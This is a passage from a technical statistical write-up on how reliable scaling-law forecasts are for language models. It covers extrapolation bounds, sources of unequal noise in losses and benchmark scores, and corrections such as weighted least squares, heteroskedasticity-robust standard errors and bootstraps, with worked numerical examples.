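Suppose the developer nevertheless has a good bound on her average error, for example from the chi-squared calculation. If the family is linear, a small average error over the pilot scales also limits the error at other scales, but this isn't true in general.

The gap between two straight lines is itself a straight line. Write it as v + w·z(u), where z(u) = (u − ū)/√(S/n). Over the pilot scales, z has mean zero and mean square 1, so the average error is √(v² + w²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

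|v + w·z(u)| ≤ √(v² + w²) × √(1 + z(u)²),

and the last factor is κ(u). The error at any scale is therefore at most κ times the average error.

At the target, κ² = 1 + 3²/0.5 = 19, so κ = 4.36. If the average error is 0.02, the forecast can be off by up to 0.087, or about 9% of the excess loss. For the same average error, the limit is 0.035 at the largest pilot run and 0.143 at 10^24 operations, where κ² = 51.

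The textbook interval depends on the same factor, because κ²/n = 19/5 = 3.8 is the sum of the squared forecast weights. But bounding the forecast error through the average error overstates the forecast error. With equal noise, multiplying the typical average error of 0.013 by κ gives 0.055, while the forecast's actual standard deviation is 0.039. The first figure is √2 times larger because κ allows for height and slope errors combining in the worst possible proportion.

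More pilot runs at the same scales shrink the average error but leave κ unchanged. Only more widely spread scales, a closer target or a smaller family reduces κ. If the developer drew many scales uniformly between u = 18 and u = 20, they would be less spread out than her five points, and κ² at the target would be 28 instead of 19.

The factor κ² is far larger for more flexible families. If she fitted a parabola in u to the same five scales, κ² would rise from 19 to 432, and an average error of 0.02 would allow an error as large as 0.42 at the target. Fitting the floor and the amplitude in units of loss, with the exponent fixed at 0.178, gives κ² = 7.3, and κ² never exceeds 13.2 no matter how distant the target is. The factor is this small only because the fixed exponent already determines the shape of the curve.

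No such factor exists for the family of all decreasing convex curves, which is otherwise attractive because it satisfies the convexity premise and contains every power law with a floor when the loss is plotted against u. Suppose the developer knew such a curve exactly from u = 18 to 20, and it was a power law with exponent 0.178 over that range. Its excess loss at u = 22 could still be anywhere between 0.12 and 0.66 times its value at u = 19. The ratio would be 0.12 if the curve continued from u = 20 in a straight line at its final slope, 0.66 if it stopped falling there, and 0.29 if it continued as the same power law.

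A bound on ĝ(u*) − g0(u*) also leaves out the gap between the projection and the truth. *Global risk bounds and adaptation in univariate convex regression* (2013) has the same limitation, since its results still hold when the true relation is not convex, provided that error is measured from the closest convex curve.

### How many observations the theorem needs

Saumard's 2018 paper applies the theorem to linear families with p basis functions, the building blocks that the coefficients multiply. The corollary requires

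(ln n)² ≤ p ≤ √n/ln n.

No number of basis functions p meets both conditions at the sample sizes considered here. With the developer's five runs, p would have to be at least 2.6 and at most 1.4. With the 240 runs in the Chinchilla refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, it would have to be at least 30 and at most 2.8. Both conditions can hold only if (ln n)³ is at most √n, which, apart from trivially small samples, requires about 24 million observations and some 290 basis functions. This threshold is approximate because the corollary describes the limit of large samples. Even with that many observations, the relative deviation is 24% multiplied by a constant the paper doesn't give.

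The bound needs a lower limit on p because the average error varies widely when there are few coefficients. When a straight line, which has two coefficients, is fitted to data with normal noise, the average error is σ/√n times the square root of a chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom. Its 95th percentile is 7.6 times its 5th percentile, and more runs make the error smaller without changing this ratio. With 290 coefficients, many independent contributions average out, and the standard deviation of the average error is about 4% of its typical size.

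The upper limit keeps the quadratic part small, so it matters only when the scales are random. Neither limit suits scaling laws, which have two to five parameters. The theorem still shows that unequal noise does not prevent least squares from approaching the projection at a predictable rate, but it does not provide an interval for any scaling-law forecast made so far.

### Bounds that hold at any scale

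Research on bandit problems has produced bounds much closer to what the developer needs. In a bandit problem, a learner chooses an action, observes a noisy reward, and uses that reward to choose the next action. In the linear version, the expected reward is a linear function of the action, and the learner must estimate it even for untried actions.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, bound the error at an arbitrary point. In the developer's case, a point is the vector x = (1, u − 19), and the true coefficients θ are the height of the line at u = 19 and its slope. The estimate θ̂ comes from least squares with a penalty of λ times the squared length of the coefficient vector. With probability at least 1 − δ,

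|xᵀθ̂ − xᵀθ| ≤ ‖x‖_V⁻¹ · [R·√(2 ln(√(det V/det λI)/δ)) + √λ·M]

for every x and after every number of runs. Here V is λI plus the sum of x_jx_jᵀ over the pilot runs, and ‖x‖_V⁻¹ = √(xᵀV⁻¹x). The forecaster must know M, an upper limit on the length of θ, and R, an upper limit on the noise. The noise must be R-sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Normal noise with a smaller standard deviation qualifies, and so does mean-zero noise that always lies between −R and R.

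Statisticians call such bounds self-normalised because the matrix V, which sets the scale of the error, comes from the data. When λ is small, ‖x‖_V⁻¹ at the target is √3.8, or κ/√n, so distance affects this bound in the same way as it affects the textbook interval.

The proof starts with the sum of the noise terms, each multiplied by its vector x_j. For any fixed direction, an exponential function of this sum, with a correction for its variance, has an expected value of at most 1 after any number of runs. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues average this function over all directions using a normal distribution, which produces the determinant in the formula. The average is also non-negative with an expected value of at most 1, so it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Rearranging this inequality gives the bound.

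With R = 0.02, M = 1, λ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, the developer's interval at 10^22 is ±0.22. The table compares it with other 95% intervals for the expected value at that scale, all of which assume the relation is a straight line.

| Assumptions about noise and scales | Half-width at 10^22 |
|---|---|
| Normal noise, σ = 0.02 known | 0.076 |
| Sub-Gaussian noise, R = 0.02 known, scales fixed in advance | 0.106 |
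| Normal noise, σ estimated as 0.02 from the five runs | 0.124 |
| Sub-Gaussian noise, R = 0.02 known, scales may depend on earlier results | 0.22 |

The half-width of 0.106 follows from a simpler argument. If the developer fixes her scales in advance, the forecast error is a sum of independent noise terms with fixed weights h_j. This sum is also sub-Gaussian, with parameter R·√(Σh_j²) instead of R, and the 95% half-width is that parameter times √(2 ln 40) = 2.72. If the noise is unequal, she can replace R²Σh_j² with ΣR_j²h_j², where R_j is the limit for run j. The interval is valid with only five runs and does not require normality. To predict a single new run that is as noisy as the pilot runs, she would add 1 to Σh_j², which gives ±0.119.

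The self-normalised bound is twice as wide because it covers all targets at once and stays valid even if she looks at four results before choosing the scale of the fifth run, or stops as soon as the forecast seems precise enough. Her scales then depend on earlier noise, so she can no longer treat the weights as fixed. This dependence is easy to overlook, and *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* lists several earlier papers with mistakes caused by it.

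Unlike Saumard's theorem, these bounds have explicit constants, apply to chosen scales and hold at the target. But they require the linear model to be right at every scale, including u*. Saumard's theorem still holds when the model family is wrong because it measures distance from the projection, whereas the self-normalised bound measures distance from the truth. If the relation bends between 10^20 and 10^22, the self-normalised bound's 95% guarantee no longer holds.

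### Unequal and unknown noise

The 2011 bound already permits unequal noise, as long as R is large enough for the noisiest run. This can make the interval wider than necessary. If one run has noise of 0.04 and the others 0.02, the developer has to set R = 0.04, which nearly doubles the width of her interval.

Kirschner and Krause (2018), in *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise*, give each observation its own noise limit. They divide each run's x_j and result by that run's noise level, which makes the noise comparable across runs, and then apply the 2011 bound with R = 1. This amounts to weighted least squares, in which noisier runs count less. They assume the noise levels are known and suggest estimating them from the data as future work.

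Overstating the noise level keeps the interval valid but makes it too wide. *Noise-Adaptive Confidence Sets for Linear Bandits and Application to Bayesian Optimization* (Jun and Kim, 2024) gives a confidence set that reduces the excess width. Suppose the forecaster fits d coefficients and specifies a noise level of σ₀ when the true level is σ. Up to logarithmic factors, the width of the standard set grows with √(dσ₀² + σ₀²), and the width of the paper's set grows with √(dσ² + σ₀²). The reduction can be large when d is large. A straight line has only two coefficients, so the paper's set is narrower by at most a factor of √3, however much the forecaster overstates the noise.

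Results are better when the noise never exceeds a known limit, even if its variance is unknown and changes from run to run. *Improved Variance-Aware Confidence Sets for Linear Bandits and Linear Mixture MDP* (2021) notes that earlier confidence sets either ignored the variance or required it to be known. Jun and Kim's second method adapts to an unknown variance, but they demonstrate it on 500,000 observations, far more than any set of pilot runs. With two coefficients and a noise variance of 0.1, their upper limit for a true value of 1 was 1.01. The 2011 bound gave 1.05, and an earlier variance-adaptive method gave 7.66 despite its good theoretical rate.

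*Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (Martinez-Taboada, Gonzalez and Ramdas, 2025) gives bounds that also allow for unequal variances and for somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution has. The main term depends on the variance of each run, and the most extreme possible noise affects only a smaller correction. Suppose that the developer's noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, but all she knows about its tails is that it never exceeds 0.06. The 2011 bound then requires R = 0.06 and gives ±0.63 at the target. The 2025 bound gives ±0.38 if she adds her runs from smallest to largest, but this is still three times as wide as the textbook confidence interval.

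This calculation assumes she knows the variance. Martinez-Taboada and colleagues also have a version that estimates the variance from the data, but it requires the same variance in every run. She has only one run at each of her five scales, so she could hardly estimate a separate variance for each.

Benchmark scores are a more favourable case because part of their variance can be calculated from the score itself. If a model answers a question correctly with probability q, the variance of that answer is q(1 − q). *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) uses this relation for logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to probabilities. For right-or-wrong answers, its confidence sets scale with the true or estimated variances, so the forecaster doesn't need to supply a separate noise level. For other responses between 0 and 1, such as a score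 averaged over many questions, the sets use only the mean and don't account for the smaller variance of an average.

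## Unequal noise in benchmark scores and what it does to coverage

The textbook interval assumes that every pilot run has the same noise level. In practice, the noise in a result depends on the number of test questions, the random seed, the checkpoint (saved state of the model) that the developer evaluates, and how carefully the model was tuned. All of these can change with scale, and whether the interval is too narrow or too wide depends on where the noisiest run lies.

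### The number of questions

If a model would correctly answer a share p of all possible questions of some kind, its score on a benchmark of m such questions, chosen at random, has variance p(1 − p)/m. With 200 questions, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points at 50% accuracy and 1.5 points at 5%. Noise is therefore unequal whenever the pilot models differ in accuracy, which they must for there to be a trend to fit.

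*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits this variance into prediction noise and data noise. Language models usually sample their answers, so a model has some probability q of getting a given question right. Prediction noise comes from that sampling, and its variance is the average of q(1 − q), divided by m. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and its variance is the variance of q across questions, divided by m. The two variances add up to p(1 − p)/m. If q is 0.9 for half the questions and 0.1 for the rest, prediction noise makes up 36% of the total variance, and rerunning the same questions with new seeds captures only that part.

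*VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across three runs of one vision-language model on all five tasks measured, but it warns against reading them as confidence intervals because every run used the same questions. Even when the questions are fixed, prediction noise can be large on small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models with 20 seeds each and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. One of its tests, a mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so each correct answer adds over 3 points. But 30 independent answers can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the higher figures are probably ranges across seeds rather than standard deviations.

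### Training seeds

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter language models that differed only in their initial weights. The table compares the standard deviation across these models with the standard error from the number of questions, which is the paper's 95% interval divided by 1.96. All scores are in percentage points.

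| Benchmark | Questions | Mean score | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard error from questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causal reasoning) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 5,000 | 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Seed noise is larger than noise from the choice of questions on five of the 14 tests in Madaan and colleagues' study, including MMLU and MATH, when one standard deviation is compared with one standard error. They conclude that seed noise is generally well below the 95% interval, but they compare one standard deviation with 1.96 standard errors. Their ten models saw the training data in the same order, so the figures leave out noise from data order. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied both the initial weights and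 the data order when fine-tuning a model, and found training noise roughly twice as large as the error bar that papers usually quote.

Losses have seed noise too. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, attribute noise in the loss to data order, random initial weights and the finite size of the validation set. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022) measured variation of up to 2% of the loss between machine-translation runs. In a simulation with the same 2% relative noise at every dataset size, the fitted exponent had a standard deviation of 0.02. However, the paper says that variation should be smaller with larger datasets.

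Few public datasets contain enough repeated runs to check whether noise is unequal. Bryant and Liu examined one from a study by Muennighoff and colleagues, who trained language models on repeated text. It covers 232 combinations of model size, unique data and total data. Of these, 214 have only one run, so their noise is unknown. The other 18 have between 2 and 17 runs each. Their median spread is 0.027 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), but three have spreads of 0.17 to 0.36 nats, or 6 to 13 times the median. If the spread is the gap between the highest and lowest loss, it would grow with the number of runs, but with normally distributed noise, going from 2 to 17 runs would increase the expected gap only about threefold.

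Bryant and Liu average the repeated runs before fitting. This makes the noise unequal in another way, since the mean of 17 independent runs has about a quarter of the noise of a single run.

### Checkpoints and forecast error

Benchmark scores also fluctuate within a single training run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. They define noise as the standard deviation of scores over the last checkpoints, divided by the mean score.

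This measure requires no extra training. To test whether it can stand in for seed noise, Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise correlated strongly with both kinds of seed noise (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). But correlated noise levels can differ in size, so a developer can't simply use checkpoint noise as σ in her interval.

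Noise also differed greatly between model sizes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 15.3% of the score at 1.5 billion parameters, 5.3% at 7 billion, 3.7% at 13 billion and 2.4% at 32 billion, so the variance of the log score fell by a factor of about 40. On MMLU, noise was 1.0%, 2.3%, 0.6% and 1.2% at the same sizes, with no clear trend.

A larger benchmark does not necessarily have less checkpoint noise. AutoBencher, which has over 30,000 questions written by a language model, had more of it than a sample of 300 questions from ARC Easy.

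Heineman and colleagues then asked whether noise makes small experiments less useful. In one test, they ranked 25 training datasets using models with 60 to 750 million parameters and checked how often pairs of datasets kept the same order at 1 billion parameters. They defined a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the mean score. The ratio of signal to noise predicted which benchmarks gave reliable rankings (R = 0.79), but neither signal nor noise did so alone.

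In the other test, the researchers fitted a scaling law to results from models with 190 million to 3.2 billion parameters, then predicted the scores of OLMo 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on 30 tasks. They used the Chinchilla law to predict the model's loss on the correct answers and an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into a score. Tasks with noisier scores over the last 30 checkpoints of the 13B run also tended to have larger forecast errors (R = 0.65). In a linear fit, noise accounts for about 43% of the variation in error between tasks.

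Heineman and colleagues conjecture that noise in the target model's score limits how accurate a forecast can be, and that any smaller error is luck. Their forecasts for MBPP+ (programming problems) and TriviaQA (trivia questions) were both off by 2–3%. The checkpoint noise at 13 billion parameters was 5.6% of the score on MBPP+ but only 0.2% on TriviaQA. If the noise is normally distributed, even a perfect curve would come as close as the MBPP+ forecast only about a third of the time. The TriviaQA error is more than ten times the noise, so it must come mostly from something else, such as the fitted curve.

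Noisy tasks may also be harder to fit for other reasons, so the correlation does not prove that noise causes forecast errors. For better evidence, the researchers averaged the last checkpoints of each pilot model and refitted the same curve. For loss on the correct answers, the forecast error fell on 20 of the 30 tasks. On GSM8K it fell from 7.46% to 3.85%, while on HumanEval it rose from 7.71% to 8.85%. If averaging made no difference and the tasks were independent, at least 20 tasks would improve about 5% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

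### Tuning in small models

Imperfect tuning affects small models most. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, and 28.1% did at 134 million. At those rates, a developer who tries four random configurations at each size has a 28% chance of getting that close with the small model and a 73% chance with the large one. For a 95% chance, she would need 37 configurations at the smaller size and 10 at the larger.

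Lourie and colleagues also show that, if seed noise is negligible, the average gap between the best loss from M random configurations and the lowest achievable loss is proportional to M^(−2/γ). Here γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent directions in which changing the training settings noticeably changes the loss near the optimum. In their experiments, γ fell towards one as models grew. A search that needs 100 tries when γ = 2 needs about 14 when γ = 1 and about 858 when γ = 3.

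The gap also varies between searches. When γ = 2, its standard deviation is about as large as its mean, so poor tuning adds scatter as well as biasing the slope. With 4 configurations per size, Lourie and colleagues could not see a scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

The smallest run isn't always the noisiest, though. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that adding a larger model to a fit sometimes made the forecast worse, and attributed this to greater variance in the performance of large models. One example is a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family.

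### How transforming a score changes its noise

Forecasters often transform scores so that the trend becomes closer to a straight line. If f is the transformation, the standard deviation of the transformed score is approximately |f′(p)| times that of the original. For the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the derivative is 1/(p(1 − p)), which gives a standard error of

1/√(m·p(1 − p)).

The table shows the noise from 200 questions on three scales.

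| Accuracy | Standard error of the accuracy | Of the log-odds | Of the logarithm of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 points | 0.32 | 0.016 |
| 50% | 3.5 points | 0.14 | 0.071 |
| 95% | 1.5 points | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The raw score is noisiest at 50% accuracy, where the log-odds are least noisy. The logarithm of the error rate, which is commonly plotted for power laws, is least noisy for the weakest models and most noisy for the strongest. So a statement such as "the small runs are noisier" needs to specify the scale. The arcsine of √p has the same standard error, 0.035, at every accuracy, but it equalises only the noise from questions.

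These approximations fail at very low accuracy. A model with a 1% chance of answering each question correctly has a 13% chance of getting all 200 wrong, which makes its measured log-odds minus infinity.

Subtracting a floor also magnifies noise relative to the signal that remains. The ten models of Madaan and colleagues averaged 25.86% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Their standard deviation across seeds was 0.57 points, two-thirds of their margin over guessing. Subtracting E from L in ln(L − E) has the same effect.

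Replacing accuracy with a continuous measure, such as the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, can reduce noise. Madaan and colleagues found that the ratio of mean to standard deviation was higher for continuous measures on every benchmark where they compared the two. But that ratio can also be high for a measure that barely changes between good and bad models. The signal measure of Heineman and colleagues avoids this problem.

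### The true variance of the forecast

Write σ_j for the standard deviation of the noise in pilot run j. If the errors are independent, the variance of the forecast Σh_jY_j is

Σh_j²σ_j².

The equal-noise formula uses Σh_j² × s² instead, where s² comes from the residuals. Noise in different runs does not affect the residuals equally. The expected sum of squared residuals is Σr_jσ_j², with

r_j = 1 − 1/n − (u_j − ū)²/S.

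In the example, the values of r_j from the smallest run to the largest are 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. They are lower at the ends because the fitted line tilts towards an outlying end point, which leaves a smaller residual. They add up to n − 2 = 3, so the formula gives, on average, a variance of

Σh_j² × Σr_jσ_j²/(n − 2).

This equals the true variance when all the σ_j are the same. Otherwise it can be too high or too low, because noise at the ends affects the forecast most and the residuals least.

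Suppose the noise in one run is 0.06, three times as large as in the other four. If the noisy run is the largest one, the true variance is 1.84 × 0.0004 + 1.96 × 0.0036 = 0.0078, so the standard error is 0.088. The formula gives a variance of 3.8 × (2.6 × 0.0004 + 0.4 × 0.0036)/3 = 0.0031, so its standard error is 0.056. The table also shows the coverage of the nominal 95% confidence interval when the noise is normally distributed, both for the original five runs and for a study that repeats all five many times.

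| Run with noise of 0.06 | True standard error | Standard error from the formula | Coverage with five runs | Coverage with many repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.088 | 0.056 | 92% | 84% |
| Smallest | 0.069 | 0.056 | 95% | 93% |
| Middle | 0.041 | 0.069 | 98% | 99.8% |

Noise in the largest run makes the interval too narrow, and noise in the middle run makes it too wide. With only five runs, coverage falls less than you would expect from the standard errors. If only the largest run is off, by an amount e, the forecast moves by 1.4e. But the residuals grow too, and with the multiplier of 3.182 the half-width becomes about 2.3e, so the interval still contains the true value. It misses only when errors in several runs combine.

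Adding more repeats removes this accidental protection, because the multiplier falls toward 1.96 and s² approaches the plain average of the five noise variances. The interval narrows, but its coverage moves further from 95%.

### The noise of the new run

A prediction interval must also account for the noise of the new run at u* = 22, which the textbook formula assumes is equal to the noise of the pilot runs. If all five pilot runs have noise of 0.02 but the new run has 0.06, the forecast error has a standard deviation of 0.072, while the formula gives 0.044. The 95% prediction interval then has only 85% coverage. With very many pilot runs, coverage would fall to 49%, because only the new run's noise would remain and the interval would allow for only a third of it.

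The logarithm alone can produce such a difference. Suppose the noise in the loss itself is the same at every scale, and the excess loss falls with the exponent of 0.178 used earlier. If the noise in ln(L − E) is 0.02 at the middle run, it is 0.013 at the smallest run, 0.030 at the largest and 0.068 at the target. The forecast error then has a standard deviation of 0.084, compared with 0.047 from the formula. Most of the formula's underestimate comes from the noise in the new run. Weighting the pilot runs by their noise would not fix this, since the developer would still need to estimate the noise at the target.

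On a benchmark with m questions, a forecaster can calculate the part of the noise variance that comes from the number of questions by putting the forecast score p into p(1 − p)/m. Seed and checkpoint noise are harder to predict. Using the GSM8K noise of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for a 32-billion-parameter model would overstate it by a factor of six, and on MMLU there is no trend to extrapolate. Even measuring the noise at one scale takes a fair amount of data. When Heineman and colleagues estimated it from five checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model, the result was within 20% of the value from 30 checkpoints at most 55% of the time on any benchmark.

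### Errors that runs share

All of these calculations assume independent errors, but pilot models usually answer the same questions. If the benchmark happens to contain unusually hard ones, every score is too low. The variance of the forecast then includes a covariance for each pair of runs:

ΣΣh_jh_k·Cov(Y_j, Y_k).

Whether correlated errors matter depends on what the developer wants to predict. Suppose that all errors have standard deviation σ on the fitted scale, and that any two have a correlation of 0.5 because of the shared questions. An error common to all runs does not appear in the residuals, so s² averages only 0.5σ², and the formula gives a prediction variance of 4.8 × 0.5σ² = 2.4σ². This is exactly right if the new model is scored on the same test. The weights h_j add up to 1, so the common error shifts the forecast and the new result equally and cancels in their difference. *Measuring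 all the noises of LLM Evals* recommends comparing two models question by question for the same reason.

If the new model faces fresh questions, or the developer cares about ability on such questions in general, none of the error cancels. The variance of the prediction error is 3.4σ² with a fresh test, and the interval is 16% too narrow. More pilot runs on the old questions would not reveal this problem.

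Real correlations are unlikely to be this uniform, because models of similar size probably fail on more of the same questions than models of very different size. If so, the errors resemble the correlated errors between neighbouring runs described earlier, which tilt the line and make the interval too narrow even for the same test.

Fine-tuning studies have a similar problem when several results come from one pretrained model. Luck in pretraining affects every result at that scale, so the repeats are less independent than they look. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) found that a simple bootstrap over all the fine-tuned results accounted only for variation between fine-tuning seeds. Changing the resampling to allow for variation between pretraining runs made the confidence intervals considerably wider.

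## Corrections for unequal noise

When the largest pilot run is three times as noisy as the others, the forecast at 10^22 operations has a true standard error of 0.088, but the textbook formula gives 0.056. The developer can refit the line with less weight on the noisy run, keep the line and change its standard error, resample her data, or pay for more runs.

### Weighted least squares

Weighted least squares picks the line that minimises Σw_j(Y_j − g(u_j))², with w_j = 1/σ_j². A run with three times the noise gets a ninth of the weight. Write W for the sum of the weights, ū_w for the weighted average scale, and S_w for Σw_j(u_j − ū_w)². The variance of the forecast is then

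1/W + (u* − ū_w)²/S_w.

If the relation is a straight line and the weights are right, weighted least squares has the smallest variance of any unbiased weighted sum of the results. If the noise is also normal with known variances, the 95% confidence interval has exactly 95% coverage, even with five runs.

In the example, the standard error falls from 0.088 to 0.055, and the interval is ±0.108. The forecast weight of the largest run drops from 1.4 to 0.33, while that of the second largest rises from 0.8 to 1.87. Most of the reduction in standard error comes from nearly ignoring the noisy run, since dropping it entirely would give a standard error of 0.059.

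The correct weights are sometimes known. If each result is an average over a different number of seeds and single runs are equally noisy, the weights are the numbers of seeds. For benchmark scores, the forecaster can compute the noise from the number of questions and the score, but should use the fitted score. With the observed score, a model that gets all 200 questions wrong would have an estimated variance of zero and therefore infinite weight.

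The analyst usually has to estimate the weights, and five runs are far too few for that. Using 1/e_j², where e_j is the residual of run j, gives the most weight to runs that happen to land near the line. If she keeps reweighting and refitting, the line tends to end up passing exactly through two of the runs, with a reported standard error of zero. Two seeds per scale are not much better, because two scales with the same true noise would have estimated variances that differ by a factor of nine or more in 41% of cases. With ten seeds per scale, this happens in only 0.3% of cases.

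Econometricians more often fit a smooth variance function, such as a line fitted to the logarithm of the squared residuals. But a single squared residual is a very poor estimate of a variance. Even if the developer could observe the true errors, a change of one standard error in the fitted trend would change the estimated ratio of variances between her smallest and largest runs by a factor of 17.

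The variance function can also be wrong, and Sterchi and Wolf (2017) point out that the standard inference from weighted data is then invalid. Suppose the developer believes that small runs are noisy and gives her smallest run a ninth of the weight, but the largest run is the noisy one. Her true standard error rises to 0.111, which is worse than without weights, while the weighted formula gives 0.048. Her nominal 95% interval therefore has 60% coverage. Chaudhuri (2019) says weighting is rare in modern economics because weighted standard errors are not guaranteed to be smaller than ordinary ones when the variance function is wrong.

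Romano and Wolf (2017), in *Resurrecting weighted least squares*, argue for weighting anyway, combined with the robust standard errors described below. They prove that the resulting inference is valid in large samples even if the variance model is wrong. *Subscedastic weighted least squares estimates* (2024) gives conditions under which wrong weights still beat ordinary least squares as the sample grows. It also suggests adding the same small amount to every weight as a precaution, which moves the fit towards the unweighted line. Both results concern large samples, so neither gives a guarantee for a fit to five runs.

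### Sandwich standard errors

The second approach keeps the ordinary forecast Σh_jY_j and replaces the unknown variances in Σh_j²σ_j² with squared residuals:

Σh_j²e_j².

This is the estimator the econometrician Halbert White published in 1980, applied to a forecast. It requires no model of how the noise varies. In matrix form it is (XᵀX)⁻¹(Σe_j²x_jx_jᵀ)(XᵀX)⁻¹, where X is the matrix with rows x_j. It is nicknamed the "sandwich" because the two outer factors enclose the residuals. A single squared residual is a poor estimate of its run's noise variance, but with many runs the errors average out and the sum approaches the true variance.

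This estimate is too small when there are few runs, because each run pulls the fitted line toward its own result and so shrinks its residual. A run's leverage is how far the fitted line moves at that run's scale when its result moves by one unit. In the example, the leverages are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, so the residuals understate the noise most at the smallest and largest scales, where the forecast is most sensitive to it.

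The standard corrections enlarge the residuals. Kranz (2024), in *From Replications to Revelations*, lists them as factors applied to each squared residual, where ℓ_j is the leverage and K is the number of fitted coefficients:

- HC0, White's original, uses 1.
- HC1 uses n/(n − K).
- HC2 uses 1/(1 − ℓ_j).
- HC3 uses 1/(1 − ℓ_j)².
- HC4 uses 1/(1 − ℓ_j)^δ, where δ is nℓ_j/K but at most 4.

HC2 is unbiased when the noise is equal, because the expected squared residual is then (1 − ℓ_j)σ². But part of that residual comes from noise in the other runs, so if run j is much noisier than the rest, its squared residual averages only about (1 − ℓ_j)²σ_j². HC3 corrects for this by dividing the squared residual by (1 − ℓ_j)². The rescaled residual e_j/(1 − ℓ_j) is the error in predicting run j from a line fitted to the other runs.

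The table applies these formulas to the example, taking the square root of the average variance estimate in each case.

| Method | Equal noise of 0.02 | Largest run has noise of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| True standard error | 0.039 | 0.088 |
| Textbook formula | 0.039 | 0.056 |
| HC0 | 0.027 | 0.047 |
| HC1 | 0.034 | 0.060 |
| HC2 | 0.039 | 0.069 |
| HC3 | 0.059 | 0.106 |
| HC4 | 0.047 | 0.084 |

White's original estimator is less accurate than the textbook formula, even when the noise is unequal, which is the case it was designed for. The HC3 estimate is about 20% too large when the largest run is noisy and 50% too large when the noise is equal.

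An HC3 variance estimate that is accurate on average can still give intervals with poor coverage. In the noisy case, about three quarters of the HC3 variance comes from the largest run's residual. With normally distributed noise, a squared residual is below a tenth of its average about a quarter of the time, so the interval will sometimes be far too short.

Kranz tested how much this matters in practice, using 608 regressions with fewer than 1,000 observations each, taken from published economics articles. He kept the real predictors, simulated normal noise with unequal variances, and counted how often 5% tests rejected a true value, which is how often a 95% interval misses it. Among the 2,544 coefficients in regressions where no observation had a leverage of one, the results imply average coverage of 93.5% for HC1, 94.1% for HC2 and 95.9% for HC3. Across all 3,280 coefficients, HC1 and HC2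 had more excess rejections than the textbook formula. HC1 is nevertheless the default in the statistics package Stata, and 98% of the robust regressions in Kranz's survey of economics code used it.

Despite these averages, a few intervals had coverage below 50% with each of HC1 to HC4, and in all of these a handful of observations determined the coefficient. *A Beta-Based Heteroskedasticity-Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimator* (2026) simulated data that included high-leverage observations and found that the errors of HC3 and HC4 were better controlled but shrank only slowly as the sample grew.

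Kranz's remedy is a larger t multiplier. He computes an effective sample size from how concentrated the influence is, which for a forecast is (Σh_j²)²/Σh_j⁴, and subtracts one to get the degrees of freedom. Combined with HC2, this nearly eliminated excess rejections in his simulations, as did a jackknife method by the econometrician Bruce Hansen. The developer's effective sample size is 2.7, which gives 1.7 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of about 5.0. With the typical HC2 standard error of 0.069, her interval is ±0.35, or from 30% below the forecast excess loss to 41% above it. This interval reflects her uncertainty but is not very informative, and Kranz's evidence comes from regressions with many more observations than hers.

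### Bootstraps

A bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. The forecaster generates many artificial datasets from her own, refits the curve to each, and uses the spread of the forecasts to set the interval. She can do this for any curve, including one with an unknown floor, but different ways of generating the datasets make different assumptions about noise.

The pairs bootstrap draws whole runs with replacement. It allows for unequal noise because each result stays with its scale. Besiroglu and colleagues resampled 240 runs this way for the Chinchilla refit. With five runs, there are only 126 distinct resamples, and a third of all draws leave out the largest run. Nearly 4% of draws contain only two neighbouring runs, such as those at 10^18 and 10^18.5, and extrapolating a line through two runs that close together gives a very unreliable forecast. Draws like these can determine the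 ends of a 95% interval. Horowitz (2018), in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, adds that the method can be inaccurate because it does not impose the condition that noise has mean zero at every scale.

The residual bootstrap keeps the scales fixed and adds to each fitted value a residual drawn at random from all the runs, which is valid only if every run has the same noise distribution. In the example, the large error of the biggest run is as likely to be added to the middle run, where it hardly affects the forecast, as to the biggest. The resulting variance is Σh_j² times the average squared residual, which is the textbook formula with a divisor of n instead of n − 2. It therefore also assumes equal noise, and the larger divisor biases it downward. When the largest run is noisy, the bootstrap gives a standard error of 0.043, half the true value.

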